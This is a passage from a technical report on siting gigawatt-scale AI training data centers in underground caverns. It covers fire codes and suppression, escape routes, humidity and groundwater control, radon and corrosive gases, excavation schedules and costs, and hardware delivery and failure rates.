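The US National Fire Protection Association's battery standard, NFPA 855, applies once a single fire area holds more than 20 kWh of lithium-ion batteries. Running the gigawatt case for five minutes would take 83 MWh, more than 4,000 times that threshold. Even 90 seconds of backup would take 3.25 kWh per rack, so seven racks in one fire area would exceed it.

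*NFPA Code Changes Affecting Batteries* (Ashton, 2026) says the 2026 edition removes a table of maximum quantities. *Battery Energy Storage Fire Safety*, from the trade website FireProtectionFinder, says the edition requires a hazard analysis and puts more emphasis on containing a fire than on extinguishing it. American fire codes have generally barred large lithium-ion systems from floors below the exit level unless the local fire authority approves them. Most jurisdictions adopt new editions 1 to 20 years late, according to Ashton, so local rules can differ.

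Keeping the large batteries on the surface avoids much of this problem. Batteries that run the 50 MW of safety and cooling equipment for five minutes would hold only about 4 MWh and could stand near the entrances. If the oil-filled main transformers are underground, their chamber needs a pit large enough to catch all the oil. Transformers next to the halls can use solid resin insulation instead of oil.

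**Fire walls** limit a fire's heat and its air supply. A fire releases about 3 million joules for each kilogram of air it uses, and flames usually die when the oxygen falls from 21% to about 15%. A closed stretch of cavern 75 m long, with a cross-section of 380 square meters, holds 34 tonnes of air, enough to burn only about 650 kg of oil. To keep fresh air out, the doors must close automatically and builders must seal every gap around pipes and cables. Chlorine-free cable insulation is also worth the cost, because smoke from ordinary PVC can corrode electronics.

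Early detection systems draw air through small pipes to a sensitive smoke detector. Fans in a computer hall dilute smoke quickly, so some of the pipes should sample air at the coolers, where the airflow comes together. NFPA 75, the American standard for computer rooms, generally requires automatic detection and walls that resist fire for at least an hour.

**Inert gas** puts out flames by lowering the oxygen level. Bringing the 75 m stretch down to 12.5% oxygen would take about 15,000 cubic meters of nitrogen or a similar gas, which would fill roughly 400 large high-pressure cylinders. One set of cylinders could serve many compartments. People have to leave before the gas is released, and the displaced air needs a vent. Goonan warns that gas doesn't work if a door stays open, a detector fails or the fire is deep inside a pile. Using gas on a battery fire can also create an explosion risk.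 At a battery site in Arizona in 2019, a gas system discharged, but the cells kept producing flammable gas. More than two hours later, firefighters opened the door and an explosion seriously injured four of them.

Water mist cools the fire as its droplets evaporate. Absorbing all the heat from a 5 MW fire takes about 2 kg of water a second if every drop turns to steam, but in practice many drops miss the hot parts. Ordinary sprinklers use more water but are simpler. For a cavern, Goonan suggests a tank of roughly 950 to 3,800 cubic meters and at least two pumps. Foam could back up the sprinklers, but it would probably ruin many of the computers it touched.

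A **reduced-oxygen** system keeps a room at perhaps 15% oxygen all the time, so most materials will not catch fire. People can work there only for limited periods and may need medical checks. If a million-cubic-meter cavern were ventilated at 93 m³/s, about 26 m³/s of that would have to be extra nitrogen. The method makes more sense for a small room that people rarely enter.

**Smoke extraction** needs fans and ducts that can withstand heat. A 5 MW fire might produce 20 to 30 m³/s of smoke, enough to fill a 75 m length of one storey in six to nine minutes. Replacing the air at 41 m³/s would limit its average warming to 100°C, even if the walls absorbed no heat. An 80 MW oil fire would need about 660 m³/s to stay within the same limit, so it is better to keep the oil elsewhere than to build a smoke system for it.

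### Getting people out

The main American standard for buildings in caverns is NFPA 520, *Standard on Subterranean Spaces*, whose current edition is from 2025. *Underground Fire Protection Criteria* (2017), a draft from the US Department of Energy, describes the requirements of an older edition. That edition limited the distance to an exit or refuge to 2,000 feet (610 m), which takes about ten minutes to cover at 1 m/s. It also required walls with two hours of fire resistance between the refuge and the rest of the site.

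A refuge is a sealed room with its own fresh air, where people can wait if they cannot reach the surface. The older edition required 0.93 square meters of floor and about 0.01 cubic meters of air per second for each person, and air pressure slightly higher than outside to keep smoke out. DOE's draft adds a week of supplies and space for 25% more people than expected. A refuge for 500 people would then need about 580 square meters, less than 1% of the floor in the gigawatt case.

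Each refuge needs to be large enough for the people who will go to it. In one CERN simulation that Priest presents, 74 people crowded into a safe area while up to 64 others waited outside.

NFPA 520 excludes working mines, and Priest notes that it was not intended for places people can reach only by hoist or elevator. For such sites, DOE's draft borrows from American mine rules. The site must have at least two escape routes to the surface, placed so that damage to one does not weaken the other. If either route would take someone more than an hour, that person must be able to reach a refuge within 30 minutes.

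Local rules can add further limits. Kansas City, Missouri's *Underground Space*, which covers buildings in old limestone mines, requires an exit or refuge within 122 m of any point in a building with automatic fire protection, or within 61 m without it. The city does not allow high-hazard uses in these mines, which could rule out a large battery room, depending on how officials classify it.

New caverns could meet such distance limits with cross-tunnels through the 45 m pillars that separate neighboring halls. People could pass through two fire doors into the next hall and leave from there. Many long rail tunnels use the same arrangement.

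### One fire in the gigawatt case

Goonan's standard compartment for records has a floor area of 40,000 square feet (about 3,700 square meters) and walls that resist fire for four hours. In a two-storey cavern 25 m wide, a compartment of that size would be about 75 m long. The gigawatt case would need 19 to 28 of them, each with 250 to 370 racks. One fire would therefore directly affect 4 to 5% of the racks.

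Kansas City's code allows much larger compartments. With automatic fire protection, an office or similar building in the mine can cover about 41,800 square meters, or 40 to 60% of the floor in the gigawatt case. A developer that wanted to protect its training run would have to go well beyond what the code requires.

Because the training is synchronous, even a fire in one small compartment would stop the whole run. The operator would have to clear the smoke and check the other halls before restarting. The next table assumes the fire starts halfway through a 90-day run. The lengths of the first two stoppages are guesses.

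| Extent of the fire | Racks lost | Whole site stopped for | Planned computing lost by day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compartment | 5% | 3 days | About 6% |
| One of four caverns | 25% | 7 days | About 18% |
| Whole site, as long as Americold | 100% | More than 4 months | 50% |

For the first case, the calculation is 3 ÷ 90 + 5% × 42 ÷ 90 ≈ 6%. Three days is optimistic, because most of Daejeon's undamaged systems were still offline three days later. Keeping the outage to three days would require separate power, cooling and air for each compartment, so that the operator could isolate one without shutting down the others.

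The internal walls would need little concrete. Four to six caverns would need 15 to 22 walls in total, each about 380 square meters. At 30 cm thick, they would take 1,700 to 2,500 cubic meters of concrete. A second escape tunnel, 1 km long and 25 square meters in cross-section, would add 25,000 cubic meters of digging, or 2 to 3% of the total. It could also carry the spare pipes and cables the site needs anyway.

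An old mine with only one usable shaft is a much worse candidate. The operator would have to dig a second way out before many people could work there, and at great depth that could cost more than all the other fire precautions combined. If that were impossible, fire safety alone would be a good reason to reject the mine.

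## Can the air be kept dry and clean?

On a hot, humid day, drying the fresh air for the gigawatt case would take about 5 MW of cooling, or half a percent of the heat the site has to remove. Groundwater is a bigger risk because it can enter a hundred times faster than moisture in the air does. At some sites, it would flood the halls within hours if the drainage failed.

### Why underground air is damp

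Relative humidity is the amount of water vapor in the air as a percentage of the most it can hold at that temperature. Warmer air can hold more, about 23 grams per cubic meter at 25°C but only 11 at 12°C. The dew point is the temperature at which cooling air becomes saturated. Water condenses on any surface colder than the dew point, as it does on a cold bottle in summer.

Air in a cave or mine may touch wet rock for days, absorbing water until it is nearly saturated. Ventilation can make the damp worse in summer. Outside air at 30°C and 80% relative humidity has a dew point of about 26°C, so water condenses from it onto rock or pipes at 12°C. Cold winter air holds little water and dries the tunnels. At the Canfranc laboratory under the Pyrenees, the air is more humid in summer than in winter, according to *Long term measurement of the 222Rn concentration in the Canfranc Underground Laboratory*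 (2022).

Computers lower the relative humidity of the air by warming it. Saturated air at 12°C drops to 44% relative humidity when warmed to 25°C, if it takes up no more water. But warm air also evaporates water from wet walls. In a hall at 30°C with a dew point of 15°C, a square meter of wet rock might lose 1.3 kg of water a day. If all 110,000 to 160,000 square meters of cavern surface in the gigawatt case were wet, 1.7 to 2.4 kg of water would evaporate every second, and the air coolers or dryers would have to remove it.

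Condensation is most likely in cool places, such as entrance tunnels and halls whose machines have not started yet. Rock at 11.6°C, the temperature SKB gives for Forsmark, would collect water even from air that meets the usual humidity limits for computer rooms. The operator would need to keep the dew point below about 10°C until the walls warmed.

### Limits for computer rooms

Most data centers follow guidelines from ASHRAE, the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers. The current edition is the fifth, from 2021, according to *The common misconceptions of using the ASHRAE Thermal Guidelines*, a Data Center Dynamics article by two of the society's committee chairs. The "recommended" range is meant for reliable long-term operation. The wider "allowable" range is where manufacturers have tested that the equipment works.

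| | Recommended | Allowable, class A1 |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 18–27°C | 15–32°C |
| Relative humidity | 8–70%, or at most 50% where corrosion is high | 8–80% |
| Dew point | −9 to 15°C | −12 to 17°C |

The temperatures and humidities come from Van Geet and Sickinger's *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* (2024). The recommended dew points come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Humidity Control in Data Centers*, which describes an earlier edition, but the 2021 edition kept them. The allowable dew points come from a weaker source, Dataconomy's *What are temperature and humidity guidelines for data centers* (2025).

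Keeping the hall at 30 to 35°C would make the heat easier to remove, but that is warmer than ASHRAE recommends. Class A2 equipment can run in air at up to 35°C, though the operator would have to check that the storage and network machines are rated for that temperature.

Operators measure corrosion by hanging small strips of copper and silver in the room. Over 30 days, the corrosion layer should stay thinner than 300 angstroms on the copper and 200 on the silver, according to ASHRAE's *Completed Research RP-1755* (2020). Three hundred angstroms is about a two-thousandth of the width of a hair.

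The humidity limit depends on how corrosive the air is, because polluting gases do more damage in damp air. Upsite's *What You Need to Know About ASHRAE's Fifth Edition of Thermal Guidelines* (2021) explains that ASHRAE changed the upper limit after experiments that exposed copper and silver to different gases at different humidities. At 25°C, air with a dew point of 15°C has a relative humidity of 54%, which would be slightly too damp for a mine with corrosive air.

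### Drying the fresh air

The gigawatt case's three-hourly air change, rounded up from 93 to 100 m³/s, brings in about 113 kg of dry air a second. At 30°C and 80% humidity, each kilogram of dry air carries 21.6 grams of water vapor. At a dew point of 15°C it carries 10.6 grams. Drying the air therefore removes:

113 × (0.0216 − 0.0106) ≈ 1.2 kg of water a second

Condensing that water releases about 3 MW of heat:

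1.2 kg/s × 2.45 MJ/kg ≈ 3 MW

The usual way to dry air is to chill it until the water condenses, so the plant also has to cool the air itself from 30°C to 15°C. That adds 1.8 MW of cooling, for a total of 4.8 MW. If the chillers are as efficient as those planned for the Resolution mine, they would use about 0.85 MW of electricity, less than a thousandth of the site's power. The 200 MW case needs about a fifth as much.

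The best place for the drying plant is at the entrance, before the air can wet the cool tunnel. *The Sanford Underground Research Facility at Homestake* (Heise, 2015) reports that the facility, a physics laboratory in a former gold mine in South Dakota, has dried the air entering its clean laboratories since July 2014. Winter air rarely needs more than heating. Even saturated air at −10°C has a relative humidity of about 8% after warming to 25°C, which just meets the lower limit.

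The drying load is small only because water carries the heat out. If ventilation had to remove the 100 to 200 MW of heat that enters the air, drying the outside air in the same weather would take 260 to 530 MW of cooling, more than twice the heat removed. Van Geet and Sickinger likewise write that ordinary data centers have almost no moisture to remove because they have few people inside and take in little outside air.

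Warm cooling water also keeps the pipes dry. ASHRAE names its liquid cooling classes after the highest supply temperature, from 17°C to 45°C and above. Pipes at 17°C are only 2°C above the recommended maximum dew point, so a small fault in the drying plant could make them drip onto the racks. Pipes at 45°C would stay dry in any air people could work in. The hall's air coolers, at 20 to 25°C, stay dry in dried air, but water would condense on them in untreated summer air with a dew point of 26°C. If the dryers fail, the operator should warm the coolers' water or shut off the outside air.

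### Water through the rock

Groundwater reaches a cavern mostly through joints and faults. Measured inflows vary widely, even within one site.

| Site | Inflow | Liters a second |
|---|---|---|
| KAGRA, Japan (one 3 km tunnel), summer and autumn | As little as 200 tonnes an hour | 56 |
| KAGRA, same tunnel, spring snowmelt | More than 1,200 tonnes an hour | More than 330 |
| JUNO, China, 700 m deep | Up to 450 m³ an hour | 125 |
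| Sanford, United States | 730 gallons a minute on average | 46 |

KAGRA is a gravitational-wave detector in tunnels inside a mountain. *Construction of KAGRA* (Akutsu, Ando and colleagues, 2017) reports that rain takes two to seven days to increase the flow of water into the tunnels, and that the most water enters where they cross two faults. A survey in a dry autumn could therefore miss most of the water, so a planner needs either at least a year of measurements or a large safety margin.

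Builders usually begin by grouting the rock. They drill holes and pump in cement or resin to fill the joints, either before or after digging through them. Grouting reduces leakage but seldom stops it, and a watertight lining would have to withstand the pressure of the water outside, up to 3 MPa at a depth of 300 m. Most caverns therefore let some water in and drain it away. A plastic membrane over the rock carries drips to drains beneath the floor.

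The KAGRA tunnels slope by 1 in 300, which lets much of the water run out without pumping. The slope alone was not enough in the wetter arm, where the builders had to add two pipes with pumps to the original 40 cm drain. *Overview of KAGRA* (2020) describes vinyl sheets and plastic paint on the walls, and holes that release water from under the floor.

Sensitive equipment can stand inside the cavern in a separate building with its own roof. KAGRA's laser is in a clean room within a second room, but spring water still reached the floor. *Input optics systems of the KAGRA detector during O3GK* (2022) traces the leaks to cracks in the concrete and to anchor bolts that ran through it into the rock. Crews cut narrow drainage ditches, installed pumps and filled some cracks with resin. A computing hall could have tens of thousands of such bolts if its builders fastened every rack and pipe to the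 rock. It would be better to mount the equipment on a slab and a steel frame that don't pierce the waterproofing membrane.

Drains also need maintenance. During construction of JUNO, a neutrino detector, salty groundwater kept blocking the drains under the main hall, and crews had to clean them regularly (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *Environmental radon control in the 700-m underground laboratory at JUNO*). Drains under thousands of racks would need access points that technicians can reach without moving the machines.

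### If the pumps stop

Pumping takes little power. Lifting JUNO's 125 liters a second by 300 m would need about 0.5 MW, and lifting KAGRA's peak flow in spring would need about 1.3 MW. The danger is that the pumps stop. How fast the water then rises depends on how much empty space lies below the machines.

Sanford has a great deal of water. The old mine has more than 600 km of tunnels and shafts and reaches almost a kilometer below the main laboratory level, which is 1,478 m down. The pumps stopped in June 2003, after the mine closed, and the water reached that level in about 2008 and covered it for an estimated 16 months. Operators now hold the water near 1,830 m, and Heise estimated that it would take 12 to 18 months to reach the laboratories' infrastructure if pumping stopped. When the deepest pump failed, the water rose about 32 m in 80 days, according to Sanford Underground Research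 Facility's *Deep-water pumping resumes*.

A new cavern with no empty space beneath it would flood far sooner. The lower floor in the gigawatt case covers at least 35,000 square meters. If JUNO's inflow spread across it, the water would rise 1.3 cm an hour and be 10 cm deep in about eight hours, or three hours at KAGRA's spring rate. A 10,800-cubic-meter chamber below the halls, about 1% of the total excavation, could hold a day of JUNO's inflow. Halls that drain downhill to a valley avoid most of the risk, although the outlet can still clog.

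Heavy rain can also close a site that does not flood. Sanford stopped all work deep underground after 22 cm of rain in five days, as the facility's *Sanford Lab takes precautions after 8.75 inches of rain in five days* reports, although its main experiments were not in danger. In 2016 it installed a system that catches up to 126 liters of water a second at upper levels, before it can fall to the bottom. The facility's *Water inflow system proves effective* (2019) says that without this system, the storms of 2019 would have restricted access a couple of times, for at least a week each. A training run might continue for a week without technicians, but failed parts would accumulate and the operator would need many spares already running.

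### Radon and hydrogen sulfide

Radon is a radioactive gas that forms from uranium in rock, and breathing it over many years raises the risk of lung cancer. European Union rules require member states to set a workplace reference level no higher than 300 becquerels per cubic meter (Bq/m³), where one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. Radon is a problem for staff but not for the machines, because the alpha particles it emits cannot get through a chip's packaging.

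Radon in JUNO's main hall started at 1,600 Bq/m³. To find the source, Cui and colleagues sealed a small side room, where the level rose to about 2,700. In their model, the water flowing in contributed roughly 30 times as much radon as the rock. After they opened a gap under the door, the level settled near 1,260, and piping the water from a single spring out of the room cut it to about 400. Covered drains would therefore reduce radon as well as humidity.

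Better ventilation lowered radon in JUNO's main hall to around 100 Bq/m³, using about 52,000 m³ of fresh air an hour, enough to replace the hall's air every 2.3 hours. The gigawatt case would replace its air every three hours, which is only slightly slower, and JUNO's granite is unusually rich in uranium. The fresh air has to reach every room, though. *Measurements of Radon Concentrations Using CR-39 Detectors in China JinPing Underground Laboratory* (2018) reports averages of 53 to 58 Bq/m³ in the laboratory's ventilated areas and 345 Bq/m³ in a storage tunnel without radon control. *The Sanford Underground Research Facility* (2022) reports an average of about 300 Bq/m³ at Sanford, which is at the European level.

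Some groundwater, ores and decaying timber release hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas that also corrodes electronics. The European limit for workers is 5 parts per million averaged over eight hours. The mildest class in the usual industrial standard for corrosion allows only about 3 parts per *billion*, so air that is legal for staff could contain more than 1,000 times the limit for electronics.

Sulfur gases corrode silver parts and make copper corrosion creep across circuit boards, where it can cause short circuits. ASHRAE's *Gaseous and particulate contamination limits for data centers* links these gases to a rise in equipment failures. Filters with activated carbon or similar materials can clean the air, but they wear out faster at higher gas concentrations. Before buying a mine, a developer should hang copper and silver strips in it for several months, including the wettest season, to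 see how fast they corrode. Liquid cooling wouldn't solve this, because the circuit boards would still be exposed to the air.

### Salt and rock dust

A salt mine can be very dry, but table salt absorbs water from the air at a relative humidity of about 75% and turns into a conductive, corrosive brine. The recommended maximum of 70% leaves little margin, and magnesium salts, which occur in some deposits, become wet at about 33%. The operator would have to seal the walls and floor and keep the humidity well below the recommended maximum.

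Rock dust blocks filters and coats the fins of air coolers, and metal-bearing dust can cause short circuits. Supermicro's *General Data Center Environmental Specifications* calls for fine filters on incoming air, coarser ones on air circulating in the room, and no conductive or corrosive dust. Its general standard is ISO Class 8, which permits about 3.5 million particles of half a micrometer or larger per cubic meter. Dust from quartz-bearing rock also scars the lungs, and the US limit for workers' exposure to the fine crystalline silica in it is 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air, averaged over an eight-hour shift.

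Underground physics laboratories already keep their rooms cleaner than a computing site needs. KAGRA's builders painted the walls to hold down dust, and at JUNO, people and goods pass through air showers before entering the main hall. A computing site could manage with simpler measures: roughly 100 standard filter panels for its fresh air, sealed walls and floors, and a separate air supply for any area where crews were still drilling.

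## How long would the site take to build, and could it be kept running?

A gigawatt site in new caverns would probably take five to eight years from drilling the first borehole to installing the last rack, or about four if crews dug every hall at once. Developers on the surface can reach a gigawatt in two years or less. The digging would cost roughly 1% as much as the computers, so the delay matters more than the expense. Once the site is finished, technicians could keep it running in much the same way as a surface site, provided they can reach the racks.

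### From borehole to finished hall

Work begins with drilling, because the builder has to find sound rock before deciding where to put the halls. The Norwegian Tunnelling Society's *Norwegian Rock Caverns* (2016) calls unexpected ground conditions one of the most common reasons for delays and extra cost. Before building the Baihetan dam and power station, engineers drilled 4,500 exploratory holes totaling 200 km and dug 440 small tunnels totaling 55 km, according to Wang and Zhang. The main investigation for the much smaller Hyper-Kamiokande project took about a year.

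The crew digs the access tunnels next. It drills holes in the rock face, fills them with explosives, blasts, hauls away the rubble and knocks down loose pieces. It then sprays concrete on the fresh rock, bolts it and starts again. Asaoka and colleagues report that each round at Hyper-Kamiokande advanced the tunnel by 3 to 4 m. Work on the access tunnels there had to start 18 months before crews could begin on the main cavern.

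Crews dig a hall from the top down. They drive a tunnel along the roof line, widen it in sections and secure the roof. Then they remove the rock below in horizontal slices called benches, using quarry methods that are faster and cheaper than tunneling. Builders of six oil caverns at Mongstad in Norway reached a peak of 60,000 cubic meters a week this way. The halls in the gigawatt case would benefit less because they are only 17 m high. If the slower roof stage removes the arch and the top 3 m of wall, it accounts for about 40% of the rock.

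Crews should install the permanent bolts and anchors while they are still working at each level, because reaching a high wall later takes scaffolding, as it did at Hyper-Kamiokande. Extra reinforcement there helped delay completion by about six months, according to ICRR, the University of Tokyo institute that runs the project. A hall in good rock doesn't usually need a thick concrete lining. At the Ulriken water treatment plant in Bergen, Norway, builders hung PVC fabric inside the caverns to catch drips. Crews then install the floor, drains, pipes, cables and fire walls, and test the whole system.

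Several of these steps can overlap. At Hyper-Kamiokande, some crews installed wall support while others blasted the middle of the cavern. One hall can open while another is still being dug. At Jurong Rock Caverns, an oil store under the seabed off Singapore, the first two caverns opened in 2014 and the last three were finished in 2017, according to JTC, the state agency that developed them. Crews can work on the surface substation and coolers throughout. But benching has to wait for a secure roof, and racks have to wait until their hall is dry and free of blasting dust.

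### Rates and prices

Hong Kong is moving its Sha Tin sewage works into caverns of about 2.3 million cubic meters, somewhat more than a gigawatt site would need. The Drainage Services Department's *Relocation of Sha Tin Sewage Treatment Works to Caverns* gives the volume, and its *DSD awarded Contract No. DC/2020/05* (2021) puts the main contract at HK$4,221 million over 67 months. That is about HK$1,835, or US$235, per cubic meter. Amberg Engineering's *Jurong Rock Cavern* gives a volume of 3 million cubic meters and an estimated cost of S$950 million, or roughly US$240 per cubic meter.

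The caverns for the DUNE neutrino detectors, in the former gold mine at Sanford in South Dakota, cost far more per cubic meter. Neidballa (2023), in *Fermi Long Baseline Neutrino Facility (LBNF) Far Site Conventional Facilities (FSCF) Project*, puts the excavation contract at $204 million, and *LBNF CMGC Delivery Method* puts the volume at just over 300,000 cubic yards, or 230,000 cubic meters. The contract therefore cost nearly $890 per cubic meter. Including the $205 million for construction management and preparing the mine doubles that to about $1,780.

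| Project | Rock removed | Digging time | Average per month | Digging cost per m³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sha Tin, Hong Kong | 2.3 million m³ | 67 months (contract) | 34,000 m³ | $235 |
| Jurong, Singapore | 3 million m³ | 9 years | 28,000 m³ | $240 |
| Odda, Norway (two waste caverns) | About 585,000 m³ | About 2 years | 24,000 m³ | Not known |
| DUNE, United States | 230,000 m³ | Almost 2 years | 10,000 m³ | $890 |
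| Hyper-Kamiokande, Japan | 479,000 m³ | 51 months | 9,400 m³ | Not known |

The DUNE and Hyper-Kamiokande caverns are poor guides to a computing site. Crews had to hoist DUNE's rock up a shaft about 1.5 km deep, and Hyper-Kamiokande has a single enormous chamber that crews had to enlarge carefully. Sha Tin, Jurong and Odda all have several caverns, so one crew can blast in one cavern while another bolts the next. Larger caverns also cost less per cubic meter. The Norwegian Tunnelling Society reports that this cost halves as a cavern's volume grows from 10,000 to 100,000 cubic meters.

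The road outside can also slow the work. At Ulriken, a truck carried rock through a residential area every four minutes, and planners had recognized early that this could limit the digging. If each truck carried 20 tonnes and the trucks ran ten hours a day, 25 days a month, they would remove about 28,000 cubic meters of solid rock a month, the same as Jurong's average. A faster dig would need bigger trucks, longer hours, a second road or a conveyor.

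### One to two million cubic meters

At Sha Tin's average rate, digging 1 million cubic meters would take 29 months. At Jurong's, 2 million would take 71. A builder also needs perhaps a year for investigation and design and another for the first access tunnels. The last hall then has to be fitted out. For surface sites, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between completing a roof and starting the machines, and a cavern is unlikely to be quicker. The totals are:

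1 million m³: 12 + 12 + 29 + 5 = 58 months

2 million m³: 12 + 12 + 71 + 5 = 100 months

A crash program could improve on this by opening all the halls at once. If each of six halls is 350 m long and crews excavate the roof in two sections, advancing 4 m a day, the roof stage takes about 175 days. At the Mongstad peak rate, the remaining rock in the halls would take about eight more weeks. Crews rarely sustain their best week, so a year and a half is a more sensible target. The whole project would then take about four years, if crews hit no unexpectedly bad rock.

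Public projects usually take longer. According to the Drainage Services Department's *PWP No. 4407DS*, design work for Sha Tin began in September 2014, almost seven years before the main cavern contract. The department's *PWP No. 4425DS* lists an earlier construction stage that ran from February 2019 to April 2022. The whole project should finish at the end of 2031. Planning for Jurong took six years. A government could shorten the approvals, but skipping the drilling would risk a longer delay later.

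The 200 MW case would be quicker to build. Ulriken, with 120,000 cubic meters of excavation, is about the same size as that case. Its planning started in 2000, and construction ran from April 2004 to June 2007. The underground and structural work took two years, and most of the technical equipment took one.

At $235 to $240 per cubic meter, digging 1 to 2 million cubic meters would cost about $240 million to $480 million. Sha Tin's cost rises to about $390 per cubic meter with its design work and first construction stage included, so the total could reach $780 million. Inflation since these contracts would add more. Even at DUNE's full $1,780 per cubic meter, the caverns would cost $1.8 billion to $3.6 billion.

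The computing equipment costs far more than the caverns. Epoch AI describes Stargate as a $500 billion project that should exceed 9 GW, which implies about $55 billion per gigawatt, including buildings and power equipment. The caverns would add about 0.4 to 1.4% to that cost at Hong Kong and Singapore prices, or 3 to 7% at DUNE's.

Fitting out also costs more underground, though how much more is uncertain. At Sha Tin, the main electrical and mechanical contract is worth HK$4,633 million and the civil works for the treatment plant another HK$3,872 million, according to the Drainage Services Department's award notices. Together they cost twice as much as the main cavern contract. Most of a computing site's spending on fitting out would go on pipes, transformers and cooling units that a surface site needs too. Both Sha Tin contracts started more than a year before the cavern contract was due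 to end, but each runs for nearly five years. A developer used to fitting out a surface building in 150 days could not assume that underground contractors would match that speed.

### Starting with an old mine

An existing mine with large, dry rooms and a drive-in entrance could save most of the digging. This would save little money compared with the cost of the computers, but the project might finish two to five years sooner. The operator would still have to survey and bolt the roof, pour floors, arrange a second way out and bring in power and cooling.

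The caverns for the DUNE project were dug in an old mine reached only by shaft, and the work took about five years. The Sanford Underground Research Facility's *Largest neutrino experiment in the U.S. wins Project of the Year Award* dates it from early 2019 to February 2024. Blasting and removing the rock took only about two of those years, according to UChicago News' *The colossal caverns for Fermilab's DUNE experiment have been fully excavated*. Crews spent much of the rest preparing the mine. They renovated the shaft, strengthened the tower above it, and repaired old tunnels and the chutes that carry rock down to the hoist. They also installed a crusher, a loader and a conveyor, as described in *Pre-Excavation Activities for the Long Baseline Neutrino Facility Far Site*.

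The project's crews took heavy digging machines apart, lowered them down the shaft and reassembled them at the bottom. Even so, the site had an advantage over most disused mines, because a working laboratory already kept the shafts open and the water under control.

Thomas (2020), in *Flagship Neutrino Project Working to Keep Costs Within Cap*, reports that the project's projected civil construction costs rose by $300 million before the main dig began, partly because the cavern design changed. The preparation work had stayed on budget and schedule, but by December 2019 the project's director no longer expected to hand over the first section of cavern by October 2022.

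DUNE's builders used the mine to reach good rock for new caverns. A computing site that did the same would save little time, since digging a new tunnel into a hillside might be faster than repairing an old shaft. Reusing a mine saves time mainly where the existing rooms are already suitable. An operator should compare how long a particular mine would take to repair with the 29 months or more that a new dig would take.

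### The surface sites keep growing

Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt-scale data centers can take two years or less to build. It used satellite images, permits and company statements to measure the time from the first visible land clearing or construction until the site can draw 1 GW. This excludes planning, so a fair comparison with a cavern should also exclude the year of investigation. Without that year, the 1-million-cubic-meter dig would still take nearly four years, and the crash program would take three.

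The developer of a surface site can also start using the first building while contractors finish the others. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI forecast 18 months between the first phase and completion of Microsoft's Fairwater site. A cavern site can open in stages too, as Jurong did, but the access tunnels and roof work delay its first hall.

If the record for a single site kept doubling every ten months, in four years it would grow by a factor of:

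2^(48 ÷ 10) ≈ 28

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives 1,037 MW of IT power for New Carlisle, the record holder in early November 2026. Growing 28-fold would bring a single site to about 29 GW. That is about as much as all the world's AI data centers had at the end of 2025, so the trend will probably slow well before that point.

Known plans imply slower growth. The largest planned site on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. That is 2.2 times the New Carlisle figure after about 18 months, whereas doubling every ten months would give 3.5 times. The list gives a lower bound, because developers could still announce and finish a larger site by then. At the pace these plans imply, the largest site would be about eight times larger after four years. At either pace, a gigawatt cavern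 started now would be far smaller than the largest site when it opened. It could also be too small for the 4 to 16 GW runs forecast for 2030.

The cavern could still open with new chips, because the developer can wait to choose them until the halls are nearly ready. If work per watt keeps improving by 40% a year, as it has recently, chips bought four years later would do nearly four times as much with the same electricity. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months, faster than the record for power. Surface sites can buy the same chips, so the cavern would fall behind them mainly because it will have less power.

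Digging the caverns before anyone needs them would keep excavation from delaying a training run. Enough caverns for 5 GW would cost perhaps $1.2 billion to $3.9 billion, less than a tenth of the cost of equipping a single gigawatt. Empty caverns need little beyond drainage, some ventilation and regular inspections.

The difficulty is choosing what to reserve, because power lines and cooling have to grow with the caverns. A river needs a flow of about 400 m³/s to absorb 5 GW of heat with a 3°C rise. Empty halls would save little time without power and cooling. Epoch AI likewise doesn't count a surface building as operational until both are in place.

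A builder could instead dig one hall at a time and leave good rock for later ones. The zinc company Boliden has done this at Odda since the 1980s and now has 18 waste caverns, with the newest much larger than the first. Digging next to running computers would need stricter limits on vibration and dust than digging next to stored waste. Controlled blasting near sensitive buildings is possible. At Ulriken, the contractor measured the vibration from every blast close to homes and stayed within the project's limits. The operator would have to test what its disk drives, optical connections and pipe joints can tolerate.

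### Getting the machines in

An access tunnel about 8 m wide and 7 m high would let trucks pass each other and leave space for pipes and cables. Its cross-section would be roughly 50 square meters, and those of the tunnels at Ulriken range from 17 to 73 square meters.

Transformers are the heaviest single loads. A large 400 kV transformer typically weighs 200 to 400 tonnes, including its oil. Builders have installed comparable loads underground at Baihetan, where the rotating part of each turbine on the left bank weighs 346 tonnes. Transporters for such loads need a gentle slope, wide bends and a strong roadbed. If the tunnel lacks these, the builder can replace each large transformer with three smaller single-phase units, or keep the main transformers on the surface and use more cables.

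Delivering the racks would take far fewer truck trips than hauling out the rock. Bringing in 7,000 racks over 150 days means 47 a day, or six truckloads if each truck carries eight. A concrete floor 30 cm thick over 35,000 square meters would weigh about 25,000 tonnes, more than twice as much as all the racks.

Equipping a mine that has only a shaft would be harder. If the hoist carries one rack at a time and each round trip takes half an hour, it can lower 48 racks a day, which just keeps up with the 150-day schedule if it never stops and carries nothing else. But it would also have to carry people, pipes, pumps and steel. A second shaft would add hoisting capacity and another escape route.

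The hardware will change long before the cavern wears out. Teague and colleagues note that new generations of GPUs appear every 12 to 18 months, so about three or four would arrive during a four-year build. The designer has to size doors, lifts and corridors for racks that don't exist yet. The rock floor can carry much heavier racks, but an upper steel storey may not. If later racks use more power, the site needs fewer of them, so the main pipes and cables can stay, but crews would need to replace the smaller branches and perhaps the power converters in each hall.

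Replacing every rack once in four years would take about five deliveries and five removals a day. But a developer would probably want to replace a whole hall at once, because synchronous training runs only as fast as its slowest accelerators. With one spare hall, crews could install new racks while the old ones kept running, then empty the next hall. Enlarging a 1-million-cubic-meter excavation by a fifth to make room for it would cost about $50 million to $80 million at Hong Kong prices, much less than leaving a large part of the cluster idle for months.

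### Repairs and staff

Meta's Llama 3 run, with 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, is now an old example with old chips. In 2026, Teague and colleagues still called it the most detailed public data point, so any estimate for newer hardware needs a wide margin. If the 375,000 accelerators in the gigawatt case failed at the same rate per chip, the number of interruptions would be:

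419 ÷ 54 × 375,000 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 178 a day

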